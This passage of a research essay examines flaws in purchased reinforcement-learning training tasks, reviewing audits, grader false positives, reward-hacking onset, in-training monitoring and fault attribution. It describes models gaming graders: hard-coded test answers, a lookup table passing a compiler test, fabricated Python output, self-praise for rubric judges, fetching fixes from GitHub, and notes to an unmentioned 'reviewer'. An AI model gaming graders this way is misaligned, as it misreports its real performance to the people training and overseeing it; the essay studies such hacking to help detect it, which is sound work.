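Rajan's results also show how much the measured flaw rate depends on the model used to find flaws. He had models try to write fixes that pass the tests without solving the issue, using 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, found a passing fix that behaved differently from the reference solution on 22% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 58%. Some of those fixes may be legitimate alternatives. Still, the tests were the same for both models, so a vendor can't meaningfully quote a flaw rate for its graders without naming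 the model that tried to beat them.

### What the flaws did to training

Flaws are a good reason to call training tasks credence goods only if they affect the trained model. Zhang and colleagues tested whether they do by training the same 9-billion-parameter model on four sets of 512 tasks, three times per set. The first set came from the original collection, and the second, of similar difficulty, came from the audited tasks. The third was the original set with every task that the model had never solved replaced, which is what a simple pass-rate filter does. The fourth was the audited tasks with extra tests against false positives. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded on two benchmarks that the model hadn't trained on.

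| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% | |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% | +1.4 |
| Original, with pass-rate filter | 61.3% | 51.4% | +0.9 |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% | +3.9 |
| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% | +4.5 |

Training on the audited tasks improved scores by 2.4 points more on the first benchmark and 2.7 more on the second than training on the original tasks. The individual runs overlap on each benchmark, but averaged over both, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on original ones. Only 42 of the audited tasks had a repaired prompt, so the comparison mostly measures the benefit of replacing bad tasks with good ones, which a lab would also get if its vendor replaced a faulty batch.

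The pass-rate filter gave no such gain, although its average depends heavily on one poor run. Without that run, its gain would be 2.3 points, better than the original tasks but well short of the audited ones. The filter was also unlikely to help much, because a group in which every attempt fails doesn't change the model. It removed 40% of the tasks that reject correct work, but these had supplied only 4% of the groups through which such tasks changed the model. The flawed tasks with some passes stayed in, and they accounted for about a fifth of all the groups that changed the model.

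Zhang and colleagues turned the scripts that exposed wrong fixes into 493 new tests on 143 of the 512 tasks, enough to catch about a quarter of the false positives. Training with these tests made no detectable difference to the model. Its reward on the 143 tasks was 13 points lower than in the earlier runs, but regrading the fixes from those runs with the new tests lowered their reward by about as much, so the model had barely learned to avoid the mistakes the new tests catch. Benchmark scores changed by −0.1 and +1.1 points, well within the variation between runs. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong fixes, so they couldn't have shown whether the model now wrote fewer of them.

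Liu and colleagues found that stronger tests helped. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 4,889 tasks that had each rewarded a wrong fix, once with the original tests and once with strengthened ones. The model trained with strengthened tests scored higher at every comparison. After 200 steps it solved 59.1% of a SWE-bench Verified subset, while the other run's best score in 350 steps was 55.5%. The gap is larger than they usually saw between runs of the same training setup, but it comes from a single pair of runs.

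The two results may be compatible, since every task in Liu and colleagues' comparison was known to have weak tests, while Zhang and colleagues' new tests covered only 28% of their set. The harm from false positives is still less certain than the harm from tests that reject correct work. A preregistered comparison on short Python problems, cited by Rajan, found a difference of only 0.2 points.

### What human reviewers miss

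Expert reviewers may also miss flaws that automatic checks don't catch, as the history of SWE-bench Verified suggests. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark for such flaws, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 of the 500. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In one, the tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, a name that didn't appear in the prompt, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.

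OpenAI chose those 138 tasks because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 runs, so the sample was bound to include many tests that reject correct work, and the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks were perfect, about 16% of a collection that had passed triple expert review would still be faulty. Choosing tasks this way also gave the audit little chance of finding tests that are too easy to pass.

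OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and withdrew the recommendation five months later. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and agents and engineers then reviewed the flagged tasks separately. The agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks (27% of the benchmark). The engineers, five to a task, found 249 (34%). Neither group reviewed the tasks the filter had passed, so both counts leave out any broken tasks the filter missed.

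The agents and the engineers disagreed most about tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents named it in 4.1%. This kind of flaw also caused the most trouble in the audits of training tasks.

Dan and colleagues then carried out the most thorough repair of the benchmark. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on it and repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Probably fewer than 480 tasks had wrong scores, because in 223 of them the only task-specific change was to the grading files, for example to stop them running irrelevant tests. A second engineer solved each repaired prompt without having seen the original task or the reference fix. In the finished set of 642 tasks, every reference fix passes, every empty submission fails, and at least one leading model solves each task.

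This collection had already been through careful versions of all the usual checks when Rajan sampled 100 of its tasks. He gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 one attempt at each task with only the prompt and another in which it could also see the tests. It produced a wrong fix that passed the tests on 23 of the tasks. One such fix was supposed to rewrite search queries but consisted of a table of the 16 queries in the tests. This is some of the most direct public evidence for the first premise.

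### Can a cheap audit settle the matter before purchase?

One objection to treating these tasks as credence goods is that audits found all these flaws, often with little more than a language model and some computing time. If a lab can run the same audits before it pays, a credence attribute becomes a search attribute, which a buyer can check before purchase.

The costs support the objection. Zhang and colleagues spent at least $1.30 per task on model use, not counting some runs they couldn't price. Tasks sell for hundreds of dollars, and Mechanize, as cited by Barber and Denain, estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training. Mechanize sells tasks and has an interest in making cheap ones look wasteful. But even if its estimate were ten times too high, an audit at a few dollars per task would be easy to justify.

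The objection largely holds for tests that reject correct work. The two models in the SWE-Gym audit agreed well about which tasks to flag, with a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The ratings they gave without running any code matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks for Claude and 95% for GPT. Zhang and colleagues examined 79 tasks that the audit had cleared more closely and found flaws in only two. A lab that receives the prompt, the tests and the reference solution can now find most flaws of this kind before training.

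The same two models agreed much less about tests that reward wrong work, with a kappa of 0.50. Of the 1,854 passing fixes, Claude called 705 incorrect and GPT called 1,088 incorrect. A lab that used only one of the models would get a very different estimate of how many wrong fixes the tests passed, depending on which it chose.

Some flaws in a task's tests are also hard to find until there are attempts to examine. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 4,487 attempts that had passed the tests of five benchmarks and concluded that 34% violated a requirement of the task. On three of the benchmarks, they also had a model audit the tasks in advance, using the prompt, the tests and the reference solution but no attempts. The tests it added caught 13% of the wrong passes that the later audit found, and an existing tool for strengthening tests in advance caught 10%. Many of the errors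 depended on how a particular attempt approached the task, and nobody had thought to test for them beforehand. If these proportions carry over to training tasks, an inspection at delivery would miss 87–90% of the wrong passes that a later audit could find.

Auditing the attempts themselves is much more expensive. The full audit costs roughly $9 per passing attempt, going by Yao and colleagues' figures. One of Zhang and colleagues' small training runs produced more than 5,000 passing attempts, so checking them all would have cost about $50,000. A cheaper version audits a few attempts per task and runs the resulting tests on the rest. It found 72% of the wrong passes for 15% of the cost, but the full audit confirmed only half of its rejections.

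Auditors also disagree about what counts as wrong. DeepSWE is a benchmark whose makers wrote the tasks and tests from scratch, partly to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from GitHub. Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of the passing DeepSWE attempts they examined, while Rajan examined 1,344 passing attempts by leading models and confirmed 12 (0.9%) as wrong. The attempts came from partly different models, but that can hardly explain a gap this large. Rajan also found that 40% of the attempts he examined gave a different result from the reference on a stated requirement, but he then put these differences through two model screens and a strict review, which eliminated most of them.

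Running the code can show that an attempt differs from the reference, but someone still has to decide whether the difference is a mistake. A lab that wants its money back needs the vendor to accept that decision, but two careful auditors can currently examine the same benchmark and report error rates that differ by a factor of almost fifty.

Automatic repair has similar problems. In Rajan's trials, 62% of the tests that a model wrote to block a wrong fix also failed the reference fix. In one set of runs, a model acting as judge declared seven of eight weak tasks repaired, but when Rajan ran the tests, only one was. He later built a stricter process that runs every new test on both the reference and the wrong fix, and it produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data. However, each of those tests was written to block a known mistake and may miss a different one.

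Different audits also find different flaws. On a benchmark of scientific tasks, Rajan had an agent spend up to an hour per task trying to beat the grader, and it failed on all 61 tasks it finished. He then spoiled the correct answers for 40 tasks, for example by scaling the numbers or shuffling the rows. Five graders still accepted answers that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, so it gave full marks to a table whose other answers were replaced with blanks.

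Vendors can buy the same audits as labs, and a sensible vendor will run the popular ones before delivery and fix the flaws they find. This improves the average task, but a lab that repeats the vendor's audit will then find very little, and the remaining flaws will mostly be kinds the audit can't detect.

### From public tasks to purchased ones

Every rate in this section comes from a public collection, and most of the tasks come from GitHub, where developers wrote the tests to protect their own software. Purchased tasks could well be better, because vendors can write the prompt and the grader together, which should prevent many unstated requirements. Vendors also have paying customers who complain, and the price of a $1,000 task can cover several hours of review.

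Some evidence suggests that purpose-written tests have fewer gaps than repaired ones, though they still have some. When Rajan attacked DeepSWE's purpose-written tasks in the same way as the repaired SWE-bench Pro tasks, he could beat 9 of 112 (8%), compared with 23 of 100 for SWE-bench Pro.

Exclusive tasks may also be worse. Dozens of researchers have examined SWE-bench and its successors in public, and Dan and colleagues could draw on years of complaints, but an exclusive task gets no such attention. Barber and Denain's interviewees described quality control as the main obstacle to growth, and one researcher worried about contractors who let a language model do their work. Another, speaking of website copies, said there was "a large amount of useless bad environments out there." Auriel W likewise complains of start-ups that pitch broken software to labs. These accounts show that poor tasks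 are on offer, but we can't use them to estimate how many flaws get past a buyer, because they cover only faults that somebody noticed.

The closest public stand-in for a vendor's product may be SWE-bench Pro, which the data contractor Scale AI maintains. People wrote the requirements for its tasks and reviewed the tests, but OpenAI still judged about 30% of the tasks broken. This is discouraging because a firm has every reason to take care over a benchmark that affects its reputation. But SWE-bench Pro is only one product, built for measurement and given away, so the rate could be different in a private batch of accounting tasks.

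Coding tasks are the easiest kind to audit, because a lab can run an alternative solution and check the result. Much of the newer demand is for office tasks, such as filing expense reports or preparing slides, which a language model often grades. An auditor may have no reference solution to run for these tasks, and no clear way to tell a wrong answer from one that is only different.

The percentages therefore can't be applied to purchased tasks, but the reasons inspection misses flaws mostly can. Any grader, bought or free, will be run on far more attempts in training than anyone can try at delivery, and some of those attempts will come from models that didn't exist when the vendor wrote the task. A lab could see how its own purchases compare by running the SWE-Gym audit on a few hundred of them, probably for less than the price of a handful of tasks.

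## Flaws that appear only after many training steps

The second premise is that some flaws that inspection misses surface only after many training steps. The detection lag of a flaw is the time between the task's delivery and the first sign that something is wrong with it. The task may sit unused for weeks. Once training starts, an attempt has to hit the flaw, training has to reinforce such attempts until they are common, and a person or a monitoring program has to notice them. If this takes longer than the lab takes to pay, a careless vendor is paid before anyone notices the flaw.

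### One attempt in ten thousand

Suppose a grader has a loophole that the current model hits in one attempt out of 10,000. A lab that tests the task with 128 attempts before accepting it has only a small chance of seeing even one hit:

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{128} \approx 1.3\%$$

Training on this one task hardly improves the odds. If the lab goes through the task five times and makes 64 attempts each time, the chance of at least one hit in the 320 attempts is about 3%.

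But vendors often have reason to build many tasks on one grader template. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) describe the choice between crafting a few tasks by hand and generating many with less engineering effort on each. Their firm, Mechanize, sells hand-crafted tasks. If 1,000 tasks share the faulty template, the model makes 320,000 attempts under the same training schedule and should hit the loophole about 32 times. With 16 tasks per training step, the run lasts a little over 300 steps, so the model should hit the loophole about once every ten steps, even before training makes hits more frequent.

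An acceptance test on all 1,000 tasks would also produce hits, about 13 in 128,000 attempts, but each would look like an ordinary pass, and nobody reads that many attempts. The test also doesn't update the model, whereas in training every hit earns a reward that makes the next one more likely.

The size of this push depends on the other attempts at the same task. Under GRPO, if one attempt in a group of 64 passes by exploiting the loophole and the other 63 fail, the false positive gets an advantage of about +7.9. If half the group passes, its advantage is only +1. A loophole is therefore most dangerous in a task the model can't yet solve without it, because exploiting it is the only behavior that earns a reward.

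The example assumes that a model that learns a trick on one task will try it on the others, but models seem to differ in this. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that provoking hacking on about 750 coding problems was harder than expected. The group suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry hacking from one problem to another, and it found that OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models do so much more readily. A shared template would be less of a problem for a model that tends not to reuse its tricks.

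### From the first hit to a habit

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports experiments on how quickly training amplifies a rare behaviour. The company trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly added a reward for using a particular word. Each run lasted 100 steps of 128 attempts.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
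|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when the run ended. Prime Intellect concludes that rare hacks are "just slow" and that no level of rarity makes a flaw safe. The experiments support this for hacks as rare as about one in 640 attempts, or roughly one every five steps at 128 attempts per step. A hack that occurred once in 10,000 attempts would appear about every 78 steps, and a short run could easily end before the model learned to use it regularly.

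The growth was also uneven. In a related set of runs, the rewarded word appeared in almost no answers for most of the early training, then rose to about half of all answers within roughly 20 steps. Someone who checked such a run every 50 steps could find nothing wrong at one check and the bad habit well established at the next.

The difficulty of the official task also affected the timing. When the model got credit for that task only if it met every requirement, which it almost never did, the hidden word appeared in over half the answers by step 38. When the model could improve at the task gradually, this took 58 to 77 steps. Prime Intellect then added a rule against words containing the letter "v", including the rewarded word, "silver". The rule made the hacking worse, because the official task became harder to improve at and the hidden reward was the easiest one left. A lab that patches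 a grader by adding requirements could have the same problem.

Hacking also appeared early when the official task was too easy, but that result may not carry over to tasks graded pass or fail. In these experiments, the word earned a separate bonus. With a pass-or-fail grader, a loophole adds no reward on a task where all the model's attempts already pass.

Training may change a model while its behaviour still looks normal. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) studied what a flawed reward teaches a model before any hacking is visible. They describe the model learning to judge whether an answer is correct and to predict whether the grader will accept it. A model that can distinguish correct answers from acceptable ones has much of what it needs to exploit the grader, although its scores would not yet look suspicious.

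### Random and systematic error

Only some grader errors grow like this. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random errors from systematic ones. A random error depends only on whether the attempt was correct. For example, a glitch might flip one verdict in ten whatever the model wrote, and the model can't learn to cause it. A systematic error depends on the task and on what the model wrote. If a grader accepts any answer containing a certain word, the model can learn to use that word.

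For random errors there is a fairly simple theory. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, start from the share of correct attempts that the grader passes (the true-positive rate, TPR) and the share of wrong attempts that it passes (the false-positive rate, FPR). The difference between them is known as Youden's index:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

If $p$ is the share of the model's attempts that are wrong, then in their simplified model of GRPO it changes over training as

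$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma(p)} \, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. Above zero, wrong attempts become rarer and the model learns. At zero it drifts. Below zero, the grader favours wrong attempts over correct ones, and the model gets worse until it collapses.

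If a grader passes 80% of correct attempts and 30% of wrong ones, $J$ is 0.5. When half of the model's attempts are wrong, it learns about half as fast as it would with a perfect grader, but according to Rad and colleagues it still heads for the same final accuracy. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial noise, and learning turned into unlearning at $J = 0$, as the theory predicted.

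Other experiments are broadly consistent with the theory. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty graders, cites a run in which researchers reversed the reward on 40% of mathematics questions. The model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard test, against 75.9% with correct rewards. But there are exceptions. In the same study, a model from another family, Llama, collapsed when researchers reversed only 30% of rewards, although $J$ was 0.4. The kind of error also matters. In the Python experiments, at a $J$ of 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for a clean grader.

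Most faults in purchased graders are unlikely to be random. A missing test or an unstated requirement makes the grader give the same wrong verdict whenever the same kind of answer comes up. If all grader errors were random, delays in detection would matter much less, because a flawed batch would slow training from the first step and a lab could estimate the damage from a sample of graded attempts.

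### Why the error rate at delivery is a poor guide

Egashira and colleagues tested systematic grading errors on sums with known answers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two small models for up to 500 steps, with 256 attempts per step. With a perfect grader, the share of sums the models solved rose from about 20% to about 90%. The researchers then introduced one kind of grading error at a time.

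Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. In the most extreme case, the grader rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first it rejected almost all correct answers. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the program identifying the language. Both then learned arithmetic.

False positives did lasting harm. One grader accepted wrong answers if they were close enough to the right one. By about step 50, it was passing nearly every wrong answer the models gave. Almost every attempt then earned the same reward, so the models had nothing to learn from and their accuracy stalled. Another grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model began its answers with that word, though its arithmetic stayed mostly sound. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared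 with 85.6% with a clean grader.

When the magic word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write something that looked like a Python program and, without running any code, follow it with a made-up number where the output should be.

This collapse doesn't fit the simple theory. The faulty grader still passed every correct answer, so its true-positive rate was 100% and $J$ could fall to zero but never below it. Rad and colleagues' condition would therefore predict slower learning or drift. The likely explanation is that the model couldn't reliably produce correct answers, so training favored the method that passed more often. At the start of training, careful arithmetic passed about one time in five, while fake Python passed every time. The theory misses this difference because it treats all wrong answers as equally likely to be rewarded. Rad and colleagues note that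 a grader's error rates may drift as the model changes, in which case $J$ gives only the direction of learning at that moment.

To predict which phrases would be harmful to reward, Egashira and colleagues measured what they call conditional advantage, which is how much better or worse than average a perfect grader would score the answers containing a phrase. Rewarding a common phrase associated with bad answers led to collapse, while rewarding one associated with good answers usually led to a plateau, even if the phrase was rare at first. Rare phrases associated with bad answers tended to disappear, because ordinary learning pushed the model away from them before the false rewards could add up.

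That last result counts against the more alarming reading of Prime Intellect's experiments, because it suggests that a rare trick can fade if it gets in the way of honest success. Prime Intellect's words didn't make a story any worse, so little kept them from becoming more common. Neither experiment covers a trick that appears in only one of 10,000 attempts, since Egashira and colleagues chose their candidate phrases from those that appeared in 5–15% of the untrained model's answers.

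Egashira and colleagues took the grader that accepted near misses and halved its range of accepted errors, so that it accepted near misses only above the correct answer or only below it. The narrower grader made strictly fewer mistakes at the start but did more damage, probably because it pushed the model consistently in one direction. This is the most awkward finding for a buyer, because a lab that compared the two graders at delivery and bought the one with the lower error rate would have chosen the worse one.

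A grader's false-positive rate depends on which wrong answers the model gives. At delivery, the rate reflects the mistakes of an untrained model. After a few hundred steps of training to maximize reward, the model makes different mistakes, many of which the grader accepts. A vendor could therefore truthfully report a very low error rate for a grader that later ruins a training run.

### When hacking starts

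Office work and writing usually have no single right answer, so the grader is often a language model with a list of criteria, or rubric. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built CHERRL, a test setting for this kind of grader. They used one judging model for ordinary marks and a second that added a bonus whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the combined score and recorded the ordinary marks separately.

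This let them define the onset of hacking fairly precisely. Onset is the first step at which both the gap between the combined score and the ordinary marks and the share of high-scoring answers with the rewarded feature exceed set thresholds. Because any single pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs and took the most common result.

| Rewarded feature | Type of task | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
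|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases of blessing | Health questions | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Health questions | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Following instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| A set format | Following instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health questions | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Following instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Phrases of blessing | Following instructions | | never |
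| A set format | Health questions | | never |

The odds ratio measures how closely the feature was associated with good answers in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means that answers with the feature were more likely to be good than answers without it, and a ratio below 1 means they were less likely. Within each type of task, hacking began later when the ratio was lower. Training reinforces a harmless quirk along with the good work it accompanies, whereas self-praise has to arise separately and often lowers an answer's ordinary marks.

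A lab that ran a 100-step training trial before paying would have seen two of these eight flaws. It would have missed self-praise, which did the most damage on health questions. The model's score on a health benchmark fell from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the planted bias raised it to 47.4. In five of the six runs where hacking occurred, use of the rewarded feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset. The exception was the set format, which the small model had trouble producing even when asked.

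The onset isn't always sharp. For the set format, it fell anywhere between step 301 and step 443, depending on the thresholds. It also depends on the lab's choices and on chance. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that making more attempts per task can make the onset earlier. Gupta and Joshi describe ten training runs that used the same faulty judge and differed only in their random seed. Five collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers. A lab that happened to get one of the other five would have had no reason to suspect the judge.

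Reward hacking can go unnoticed even after it begins. Wang and colleagues tested monitors that read the model's reasoning and judged each step by itself, which missed three of the six hacked runs. An AI agent that compared early answers with late ones found all six, and the better of its two versions located the onset to within 20 steps on average. A single answer in which the model praises itself looks like a matter of style, and the pattern shows only when someone compares it with how the model wrote 300 steps earlier.

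### The next model

Most of these lags are short in calendar time. A few hundred steps may take hours for a small model and perhaps days or weeks for a large one, so a lab that withheld part of its payment for three months could catch many of these flaws. Some lags are much longer because labs reuse tasks to train later models.

The one-in-10,000 figure applies to one particular model, and a stronger model may have very different odds. If the next model hits the same loophole once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one hit in 320 attempts on a single task rises from 3% to about 27%. Rajan's comparison of two Claude models, in which the newer one beat far more of the same tests, suggests that shifts of this size are plausible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that several sources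 describe exploits growing longer and more complex. A loophole that takes six steps to exploit may cause no problems with a model that loses track after three.

Graders that rely on a language model can also become less accurate without anyone changing them. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that worked without a reference answer and rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's, because the strong model's mistakes were more convincing.

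A later model may also inherit a trick from the logs of old attempts. In another experiment, researchers first trained six models to imitate recorded attempts, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Of eight models that skipped the imitation stage, two also learned to hack, but their performance only levelled off. The experiment used too few models to give a reliable estimate of how often inheritance happens.

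The best-supported claim is that the kind of error matters more than its rate, at least for short problems and fairly small models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no studies that trained a model as an agent inside an environment, which is what labs mostly buy tasks for. Zhang and colleagues' SWE-Gym runs have begun to fill this gap, but with only one small model.

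In one contrary case, a set of weak tests for short Python programs inflated the training reward, but the amount of wrong code it accepted didn't grow over 800 steps, and accuracy on other problems was unaffected. Gupta and Joshi think checks on a fixed set of answers may underestimate how many false positives a model will find in training, but they say nobody has measured this directly.

### Auditing while training runs

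Labs can shorten the lag by looking for flaws throughout training. Egashira and colleagues tested an idealised version of this, in which a perfect grader took over at regular intervals. Using the perfect grader on one step in ten was enough to rescue most of the runs that had stalled. The "python" run needed it on every second step, and with less frequent use still collapsed, only a little later. Labs don't have a perfect grader, so they have to inspect the model's attempts.

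Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe doing this in unusual detail in *Avalon-M1*. Their company, General Reasoning, trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents, using 147 environments. They audited the environments before training, then audited the model's attempts every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each round.

Nobody could read that many sessions, so they searched for signs of flaws. They looked for commands that opened the grader's files or fetched code from the internet, sessions that ended in errors, and large groups of sessions with the same score. In one environment, which asked for a program that runs WebAssembly code, 53 of 225 sessions had scored exactly 28.74. A program that printed "error" for every input got that score, which was 75% of the best honest result. For each environment, they also reconstructed the work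 behind the three highest scores and checked what it did.

Over the run they made 305 fixes to 114 environment repositories. The most common fault, found in 60 environments, was that part of the reference answer leaked to the model, often through feedback on a failed attempt. They also corrected wrong marking or broken tasks in 34 environments. Some of the faulty environments were well-known public ones, such as SWE-Gym, which left the developers' fix in the repository's history, where the model could look it up.

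A few of the hacks would have been very hard to predict. One task asked for a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The grader guarded against memorised answers by renaming variables and changing the spacing in its test programs. An agent got around this by stripping out names and spacing and storing the right output for each program in a table. The table worked on all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247 points, while the best real compiler had scored 289. Zarov and colleagues write that "the policy" (the model in training) "is the most thorough auditor". They found many kinds of fault by looking at the model's attempts before they found them by reading code.

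When one loophole was closed, the model often exploited another. After the later fixes were removed from the history of one group of coding tasks, 24 of 66 sessions in a subsequent audit downloaded the original code or fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. A lab therefore can't assume that a grader has no remaining loopholes after a vendor repairs it once.

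Frequent audits limit the lag to a few days for faults that leave a recognisable trace. They are less effective at catching wrong answers that look right and get unremarkable scores. Auditors also need the model's attempts, which the lab has but the vendor usually doesn't.

They also take a lot of work, and a lab that adds environments quickly can fall behind. Anthropic, one of the largest buyers, describes falling behind in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company had been building monitoring tools since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose tendency to hack rewards it detected only late in training. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty.

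By spring Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, and its removals and repairs couldn't keep up with new hacks and setup errors. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, and during that time it flagged more than 10% of them for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configuration.

This is some of the best evidence on the second premise from inside a frontier lab, because these environments were already in use and Anthropic had a system for reviewing them before and during training. But it doesn't provide a flaw rate for purchased tasks. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the flagged environments came from vendors, how many had faulty graders, or how long each had been in use.

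Some of the delay also came after the first warning. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so the flawed environments stayed in training longer.

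## Flaws that are blamed on the training recipe

Attribution means working out which task, vendor or recipe choice caused an observed fault. The third premise is that labs sometimes get this wrong and blame their own training recipe for a flaw that came from a purchased task. No lab has published figures on how often this happens. The evidence comes mainly from experiments in which researchers planted a flaw and then measured how hard it was to trace.

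If a model's held-out score drops halfway through a run, a grader may be faulty or the learning rate may be too high. Tasks from two vendors may work well separately but badly together, for example if one set rewards brief answers and the other rewards long explanations. The infrastructure may also have failed without anyone noticing. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) describes a training run that silently resumed from an earlier, interrupted one and mixed the two runs' files, yet passed a simple check that training had taken place. Chance may also be the cause, since only five of the ten runs that Gupta and Joshi describe collapsed, though all ten had the same faulty judge.

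Some faults have more than one cause. Auriel W describes a mock sales database that returns out-of-date records only when it is busy. The vendor wrote the software, but the lab decided how many attempts would use it at once.

### The same loophole under 33 recipes

In *SimHack*, Deng and colleagues measured how much the training recipe matters when the flaw stays the same. They trained two small models on coding problems 325 times under 33 recipes and recorded more than 19 million attempts.

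In most of the runs, the prompt said that a function called `run_tests()` would check the solution but didn't show the function, so a model could write its own. The grader gave full marks if the solution passed either the real tests or the model's version. In 20 of the runs, passing the examples printed in the prompt was enough, so the model could hard-code those answers. Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts exploit the grader.

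The order of the problems strongly affected when hacking began. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that predicts the onset of hacking for a given recipe, and used it to choose four promising orderings. In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average with these four than with four ordinary orderings of the same problems. One of the ordinary orderings put easy problems first, which is common practice, and it led to hacking sooner than many of the others. This is possibly because the hard problems are then grouped late in training, when there are few honest solutions to reinforce instead of hacks.

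The learning rate mattered too. One of the eight recipes in the simulator's main test used less than half the learning rate of the other seven, and every forecast of its onset of hacking was exactly right. This would be expected if almost all its runs ended before hacking took over, because such runs count as having their onset at the last step. If so, a lab using the lower learning rate would have trained on the faulty grader from start to finish and seen little wrong.

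Onset also varied by chance. Deng and colleagues ran each of the eight recipes ten times, changing only the random seed, whereas a lab that trains a large model usually has only one run to judge from. The median onset of five runs differed from the median of the other five by 24% on average, and by 45% for one of the orderings.

These were small models, and the researchers had deliberately put the loophole into every problem. But the results suggest how a dispute might go. Suppose two labs buy the same batch, and one lab's model starts to hack while the other lab finishes its run without trouble. The first lab complains, and the vendor cites the second lab's run as proof that the tasks are sound. Both have a reasonable case, because this hacking required the loophole but a different recipe would have ended the run before it spread. If the vendor sold the batch to only one lab, there is no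 second run to compare, but the vendor can still suggest a lower learning rate.

That advice might work. If a lab changes the order of its tasks and gets a clean run, it will conclude that the order was the problem. But the loophole is still in the task, and the lab may use that task again to train its next model.

### The odds after a spoiled run

When a run is spoiled, the lab's own recipe is often the best guess at the cause, so a lab that blames it isn't necessarily careless. In an invented example, there is a 10% chance before a run that some vendor's batch is flawed badly enough to spoil it, and an independent 30% chance that the recipe has such a flaw. Each flaw, if present, has a 50% chance of spoiling the run, and other causes, such as hardware faults, have a 5% chance.

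The run comes out clean only if none of these things spoils it, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 0.767. The chance of a spoiled run is therefore about 0.233. With a flawed batch it rises to 1 − (0.95 × 0.5 × 0.85) ≈ 0.596. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{flawed batch} \mid \text{spoiled run}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.596}{0.233} \approx 0.26$$

The same calculation puts the chance of a flawed recipe at about 71%. The two figures don't add up to 100% because both flaws may be present, or neither. If the lab has ten equally suspect vendors and at most one is at fault, the bad result raises the chance that any particular vendor is at fault from 1% to about 2.6%, which doesn't give the lab grounds to drop any of them.

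What the lab learns next about its recipe changes the odds considerably.

| What the lab knows | Chance of a flawed batch |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| The run was spoiled | 26% |
| The run was spoiled and the recipe was flawed | 14% |
| The run was spoiled and the recipe was sound | 54% |

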